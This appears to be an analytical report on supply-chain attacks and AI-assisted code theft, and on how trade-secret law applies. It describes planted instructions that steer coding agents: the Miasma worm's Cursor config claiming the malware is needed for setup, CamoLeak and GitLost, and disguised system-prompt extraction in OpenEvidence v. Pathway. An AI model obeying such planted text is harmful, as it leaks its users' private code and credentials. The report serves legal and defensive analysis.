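Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published altered versions of it, which were available for four hours. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the attackers first put shell commands in the title of a pull request. One of Nx's workflows copied the title into a script, and the machine ran the commands. This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and it didn't involve a language model. The attackers used the access they gained to steal the key for publishing Nx's packages.

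The altered packages then searched each victim's machine for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted them to list files that might be worth stealing. Even this isn't quite prompt injection, because the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and used the AI tool as the developer would.

The AI tools gave the attackers little help. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half the victims had one of them installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and many searches by all three tools covered only Nx's own folder. Using the tools produced stolen files in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 working credentials.

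Ordinary code in the same malware collected GitHub tokens directly, and most of the damage came from those tokens. Attackers used them to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed. A few days later, attackers published more than 500 repositories belonging to another victim. Attackers could keep using the tokens because their owners were slow to cancel them. Nearly 90 per cent still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first leaked files.

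The Nx attack therefore used AI tools and caused a confirmed loss of private code, but the result would probably have been much the same without the tools.

### Miasma: five triggers, one of them a prompt

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When it obtains a developer's GitHub token, it copies its malware into the repositories the token can change and adds files that start the malware when someone else opens the project. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes five of these triggers, including commands that Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool run automatically at the start of a session, a task that the editor VS Code runs when a developer opens the folder, and a replacement for the project's test command.

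Only the trigger for Cursor is a prompt injection. It is a configuration file with a plain-English message to the agent that running the malware is a necessary part of setting up the project. A model that never obeyed planted text would have stopped this trigger but none of the others, which don't depend on a model's decision. Companies that guard only against prompt injection could easily miss the others.

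Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the company's infection to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious VS Code extension. The attackers altered 32 packages, none of which went into a released product. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that, in one independent developer's case, GitHub's logs showed the worm had used a token created in January and still valid in June. The developer had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but hadn't cancelled the underlying authorisation.

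Microsoft was the best-known victim. Constantin (2026), in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after the worm used credentials that attackers had compromised earlier. Of these, 49 belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

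Miasma is known to have stolen credentials for GitHub, cloud services and package registries. It may also have stolen private code from some victims, because a token that allows changes to a private repository usually allows copying it too. The worm was also hard to remove. On 11 June, SafeDep rechecked 123 infected repositories it had listed six days earlier and found that 86 still contained the malware, often because the owner had cleaned the main branch but left copies on other branches.

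### The biggest thefts needed no injection

GitHub lost more proprietary code than any other single company in these cases. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says that an intruder got in through a malicious VS Code extension on an employee's device, and that the intruder's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories is consistent with what GitHub has found. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) confirms that the repositories contained proprietary source code and identifies the extension as Nx Console, from the makers of Nx.

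*Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) traces the attack back another week. On 11 May an Nx contributor installed a software package that attackers had poisoned little more than an hour earlier. Malware in the package stole the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds. On 18 May the attackers published an altered Nx Console in the contributor's name, which was on Microsoft's marketplace for less than 20 minutes.

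Cisco lost code in a similar way. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), relaying a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says that attackers used credentials stolen through a compromise of Trivy to copy more than 300 private repositories. These included code for unreleased products and code belonging to customers, among them banks and US government agencies. Those customers had no way to protect themselves, which is a good reason for Pellworth to ask how its licensees store its RTL.

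### Leaks with no attacker

In the best-known case of a chip company exposing code through an AI assistant, Samsung employees disclosed it themselves, without any attack. According to Korean press reports in 2023, staff in its semiconductor business put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within about three weeks of being allowed to use it. One employee wanted help fixing code for a database of equipment measurements, another pasted in a program for identifying defective equipment, and a third submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung later banned such tools on company devices. The material reached OpenAI's servers, but there is no public evidence that a rival obtained it. It concerned factory operations, so it would not have given anyone the RTL for a Samsung chip.

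Employees still make this kind of leak possible. VentureBeat (2026) cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 67 per cent of employees use AI tools through accounts their employer doesn't manage. The figure doesn't measure leaks, but an employer can't check what its staff paste into these accounts or decide how long the provider keeps it.

Agents can now make similar mistakes without anyone pasting anything. The internal screenshots that Glow found on GitHub are the clearest example. An accident like this needs only two of Willison's three conditions, private data and a way to send it out, so limiting where an agent can publish would prevent it, but keeping strangers' text away from the agent would not.

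### How chip secrets usually leave

No public report confirms that anyone has stolen a chip design through an AI assistant, whether by prompt injection or by querying a model. Most confirmed thefts of chip secrets have involved people who already had access to them.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had taken hundreds of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, including details of the chips Google designs for AI. He copied text from the files into a note-taking program on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account.

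An insider like this knows which files matter and can collect them slowly over months. An outsider who hijacks an agent has to find the valuable files first, although the agent can help search for them. An insider with access to a company's search assistant gets the same help, and may attract less attention by asking it questions than by opening hundreds of files.

### Why the empty record is weak evidence

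A hijacked agent opens files with a key the company gave it, so its activity can look like normal work. Pellworth's log might show that the agent opened some RTL while answering a bug report, but it would show the same thing if the agent were investigating a genuine fault. To recognise a theft, someone would have to compare the customer's text with the agent's reply, and they would need a reason to do so.

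Companies also miss thefts that leave much clearer signs. The attackers who stole the Nx contributor's token deleted records of automated jobs from Nx's repositories, and Hsu says the evidence was in the audit log for a week before anyone noticed. After the 2025 attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked. The vast majority first learned from Wiz that the attack had affected them, even though the stolen data had been on public pages.

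Investigators may also misclassify an injection. If a planted instruction makes an agent reveal a key and the thief waits a month to use it, the company will probably discover that the key was misused and record a credential theft. The Cline case shows how hard it is to establish afterwards how an attack began, even when the flaw has been published and a researcher was watching the logs. Some of the many thefts attributed to stolen credentials could therefore have begun with an injection, though nothing in the accounts of the Nx, GitHub or Red Hat thefts suggests that those did.

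The public accounts are also skewed toward companies that had to notify users. Nx, Cline and Red Hat all had to warn people who might have installed altered software, and GitHub had to ask customers to replace a key that verifies its updates. A chip designer that loses RTL may have nobody to warn, and announcing the loss would alert rivals that the design is circulating.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from firms that sell defences, including Wiz, SafeDep, StepSecurity and Pillar Security. StepSecurity's report on hackerbot-claw promotes its own product as a way to block the attack. This commercial interest affects which incidents get attention and how alarming they sound, but it doesn't make the findings false, and SafeDep publishes a scan that anyone can repeat. The same interest makes the lack of a confirmed case a little more informative, because a security firm that could prove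 an injection had stolen a chip design would badly want to publish it, although its client might well refuse.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that such thefts are rare if they often come to light. If each theft independently had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, ten thefts would have a 60 per cent chance of all staying hidden (0.95^10), and a hundred would have a 0.6 per cent chance. A handful of unknown thefts would then be plausible, but a hundred would not. If the chance of exposure were 1 per cent, a hundred thefts would all stay hidden 37 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured the true figure.

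## What does the law protect?

A company that discovered one of these thefts would probably sue under trade-secret law. That law protects information only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and only against people who obtained it by improper means. Taking Pellworth's RTL with a planted instruction would probably meet both conditions, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case. A claim against someone who copied a service by querying it would be much less certain, because the law generally lets people work out how a product functions.

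### Secrecy and improper means

The American definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers designs, formulas, methods and code in any form. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. Disclosing or using the secret can also be misappropriation. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

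The EU's trade-secrets directive is similar. According to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, it protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been the subject of "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The text on lawful acquisition, in IPPT's *Article 3*, allows anyone to study or test a product that is available to the public or that they lawfully possess. The permission for lawfully possessed products doesn't apply to someone who has a valid legal duty to limit what they learn from the product. A licence could create such a duty for users of Pellworth's Verilog assistant, which is available only to licensees.

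### Does an agent with broad access weaken the claim?

Giving an agent more access than it needs would help a thief's defense, but probably wouldn't defeat a company's claim if the company's other precautions were good. Courts require reasonable measures, and a measure can be reasonable even if it fails.

Compulife, which sells life-insurance quotation software, benefited from this rule. One defendant got access by sending the company a misleading email, which nobody checked. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, Judge Brasher (2024) accepted that the company could have used a second identity check, but found it reasonable to believe someone who asked for help on behalf of a real licensee. Compulife also encrypted its database and controlled its software through licences. An owner may have a claim even if it took no precautions against the method the thief used.

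Pellworth could make a similar argument if it normally restricted its RTL to certain engineers and had them sign confidentiality agreements. A rival would reply that an agent that answers strangers could open all of it, that GitHub's documentation advised against such broad access, and that a narrower token would have taken almost no effort. This reply would be much stronger if Pellworth's managers had ignored warnings about the token from its security staff.

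A company's reliance on its AI supplier could also be questioned. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, warns companies against treating a supplier's assurance that models don't store data as a reasonable measure to protect trade secrets. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning models on one novelist's books led them to reproduce text from books by dozens of other writers. A company that had read such findings would have trouble claiming it believed the assurance.

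If Pellworth's agent posted RTL in a public comment, a stranger who had planted no injection might copy it. Under the American statute, that person is liable for using a secret revealed by mistake only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the mistake before materially changing their position. Pellworth would therefore need to act as quickly as possible to remove the comment and notify anyone it could identify. A rival that had already built a product around the code in good faith could have a defence.

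### Is a planted instruction an improper means?

CamoLeak's method would fit the statute fairly easily if a real thief used it. Using a hijacked assistant to extract private text looks like electronic espionage, and a court might also call the hidden comment a misrepresentation.

GitLost is harder to classify because its request was in plain view. A defendant could say that he asked for a file and the company's agent posted it. He could add that misrepresentation means deceiving a person, and nobody was deceived. But the request was disguised as notes from a customer meeting, and the agent had access to the private repository only because its owner had misjudged the risk. An American precedent, *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), would also help the owner. The court held that photographing an unfinished DuPont plant from the air was improper, even though it broke no other law. Brasher explains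 that, under this precedent, taking a secret without permission is improper if the owner was taking reasonable precautions at the time.

The owner's case is weakest when a chatbot reveals the information to a user who simply asks for it. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, notes that under the statute, information doesn't qualify if people can readily ascertain it by proper means. If Pellworth's assistant would tell any licensee how it chooses between two circuits, the company could hardly call those rules secret. Its claim would be better if a licensee had to send hundreds of disguised requests to get them.

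### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

The best-known lawsuit over prompt injection ended before a judge answered these questions. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Pathway, a rival medical-AI company, of trying to make OpenEvidence's chatbot reveal its system prompt. According to the complaint, Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered in September 2024 with a Florida healthcare provider's professional ID number. That November, he allegedly sent dozens of prompts that disguised requests for the hidden instructions as medical questions.

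OpenEvidence described strong secrecy measures. It said that only a handful of employees could see the system prompt, that all staff signed confidentiality agreements, and that it had trained its model to resist requests to reveal the prompt. But it did not show that Pathway had obtained the prompt. It alleged this only "on information and belief", meaning that it suspected this but lacked direct evidence.

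That gap was central to Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Pathway argued that misappropriation requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, so a failed attempt doesn't count. It said the dispute concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the bot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. It also objected that OpenEvidence had called its system prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" without describing its contents, even in a sealed filing. Some AI companies publish their system prompts, so a court would need to know what made this one special.

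Pathway's point about acquisition seems strong against a claim for damages, though the federal act also lets courts issue orders against threatened misappropriation. Its answer on the false ID was weaker. Pathway said that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no American ID number and had used his real name and email address. It also said that OpenEvidence's staff had entered false credentials to test Pathway's product, which, if true, would mean that both companies had behaved badly.

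Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025 without giving up the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a third suit soon afterwards, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports. Doximity had asked the court to dismiss the remaining case, and by late November 2025 rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of a smear campaign, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. None of the three suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether prompt injection is an improper means.

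A more recent ruling shows that an owner also has to connect the theft to the company it sues. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed, for the second time, xAI's claim that OpenAI had encouraged departing xAI employees to steal source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking new hires about their past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Pellworth could similarly struggle to connect a theft to a rival if an anonymous GitHub account planted the instruction and the rival's chip improved a year later.

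### When does reverse engineering become theft?

Reverse engineering means examining a product to learn how it works, often to build a competing one. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, says that all state trade-secret laws permit it, even when the maker used secrets to build the product. On this view, a customer who pays for Pellworth's power estimates and works out the formula behind them has done nothing wrong.

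The *Compulife* case is the main precedent against applying that rule to automated queries. Compulife compiled insurance rates into a secret database and let the public get unlimited individual quotes from a free website. A competitor's bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, according to Beck Reed Riden. The trial judge decided that public quotes couldn't be trade secrets. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, disagreed, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". A large enough share of the database could therefore be secret even if each quote was public.

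Justia's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020) explains that the court sent the case back for new findings. It did not find the competitors liable. Compulife won the second trial on its trade-secret claim, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that result in August 2024. By then the estimated number of quotes taken ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million. The trial court awarded about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. That's very little for a dispute that began in 2016, and a chip design could become obsolete during eight years of litigation.

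In *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, McCarthy (2020) criticised the first decision for expanding liability for scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. In the second, more careful decision, Brasher wrote that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and stressed that these defendants had copied Compulife's code to make their bot work. Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* notes that another court might still decide that public data can't support a trade secret claim.

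*Compulife* applies more clearly to scraping a company's documents than to training a model on its AI system's answers. A bot that collects thousands of passages from Pellworth's document index takes pieces of the secret itself, much as the insurance bot did. Someone who trains a model on Pellworth's power estimates gets only answers, from which the model learns something similar to the algorithm. Beck Reed Riden thinks a court might still apply *Compulife* to distillation. It cites the argument that extracting a model's abilities is different from taking apart a purchased product, because the model's owner has chosen to sell answers and keep the model.

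The emphasis on what a human could collect also gives odd results. In the simplest version of Pellworth's estimator, 301 exact answers reveal the whole formula. A customer typing in ten circuits an hour could collect them in about 30 hours. A rival who wanted 100,000 answers to train a rough copy would need a bot. Under the reasoning in *Compulife*, the rival with the rough copy would therefore face more legal risk than the customer with the exact formula.

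### Contracts, hacking laws and copyright

A contract can forbid copying that trade-secret law might allow. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Beck Reed Riden considers it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. Even if it doesn't, the owner can sue for breach of contract if the user agreed to the terms. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms bound nobody because the website never made unregistered visitors accept them. Pellworth can avoid this dispute by putting the restriction in the licence that each customer signs, but it would still have no contract with a stranger who files a bug report.

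The rival can also argue that it used the owner's model only to check its own. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he described using other AIs to check one's own as standard practice. Checking a model and training it can both involve sending thousands of questions and saving the answers, so the owner may need the rival's internal records to prove which one happened. If the rival then releases its model openly, a start-up that builds on it may not know where the model's abilities came from, and would be liable only if it had reason to know.

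Hacking law helps less than it seems to. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Pathway cited rulings that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the law, and that the law doesn't cover sites open to everyone. The second point was doubtful in Pathway's case, because OpenEvidence reserved the full version of its chatbot for registered healthcare providers. In *Compulife*, the appeals court left the rejection of an anti-hacking claim in place, even though the trade-secret claim survived.

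The legal case is stronger against people who use false accounts. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials to reach American models may be wire fraud as well as a breach of the hacking statute. But finding the people responsible and bringing them to court is harder. In 2024, Microsoft sued a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. According to CNAS, the named defendants are in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

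A planted instruction raises a different difficulty, because the attacker never logs in to the private repository. The agent opens the repository, using access the company gave it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that steering someone else's program counts as unauthorised access. That reading of the law seems reasonable but is largely untested.

Copyright protects human-written RTL, so a company could sue someone who published a word-for-word copy from its model. It gives much less protection against different code for a circuit that does the same thing. Compulife's competitors copied 84 per cent of its web code, but the trial court found that only 27 of the 347 lines were both copied and protected. The rest followed industry conventions or used obvious names. The appeals court upheld most of that analysis but ordered the trial court to consider whether the arrangement of the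 code was protected.

The legal status of text written by a model is even less certain. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright requires a human author, and that prompts alone usually don't make the user the author of the output. Most of the answers a rival collects for distillation may therefore have no copyright owner, unless they repeat or adapt something a person wrote. Another part of copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. According to Pathway, the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that adversarial prompts don't count as bypassing, because the system handles them like any other prompt.

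### Washington's response to distillation

The US government has treated large-scale distillation by Chinese companies mainly as a national-security problem. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation. CNAS says the office promised to share information with American developers and previewed steps to hold the foreign entities accountable. The memorandum stated policy and created no new offence.

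Congress was already considering penalties. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would have the Secretary of State assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of closed American models, and would create a public list of attackers. Those attackers could face blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. They could also be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

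The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and there is no sign that it has since become law.

The Entity List might do little to stop distillation because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answering a model query as an export that its rules control. A listed company could therefore still buy answers, although suppliers would have good reason to refuse it. CNAS recommends that the president use emergency powers to bar American providers from serving Chinese developers and to put blocking sanctions on the resellers involved in known campaigns. The developers would face the same sanctions if they didn't stop. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named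 six Chinese companies but was only advice to the industry. No sanctions aimed specifically at distillation appear to have followed it.

### Could these rules catch ordinary research?

Companies routinely test their rivals' products, and academics study commercial models by sending them many questions. A broad rule against extraction could let a model's owner threaten both. Pathway accused OpenEvidence of making such a threat by using a lawsuit over one failed chat to demand access to a smaller competitor's source code and the destruction of that competitor's products.

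OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's models. It compared such testing to a soft-drink maker buying and tasting a rival's drink, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The comparison works well for hidden instructions and private files, which the owner never offered for sale, but badly for distillation, because the copier takes only answers, which is like tasting many bottles.

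Supporters of the federal measures reply that these measures are much narrower. H.R. 8283 covers foreign entities of concern and closed American models. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as large-scale, unauthorised extraction to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its control, and says this definition should protect legitimate research. The definition would leave out an American university or a European start-up. It might cover a Chinese academic who uses a model through a reseller, because CNAS counts getting around a provider's geographic or contractual limits as unauthorised access. The provider sets those limits, so it would partly decide who had broken the rule.

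The narrow definition also wouldn't help Pellworth against a rival in California. That dispute would depend on trade-secret law, where judges have more freedom and could adopt a poor test. Suppose a university openly sends Pellworth's service 50,000 circuits to compare it with other power estimators, while a rival uses false names to send 301 and recovers the formula. A rule based on volume would make the university liable but not the rival. Judges would do better to focus on deception, which was also present in *Compulife*, and treat the number of queries as supporting evidence.
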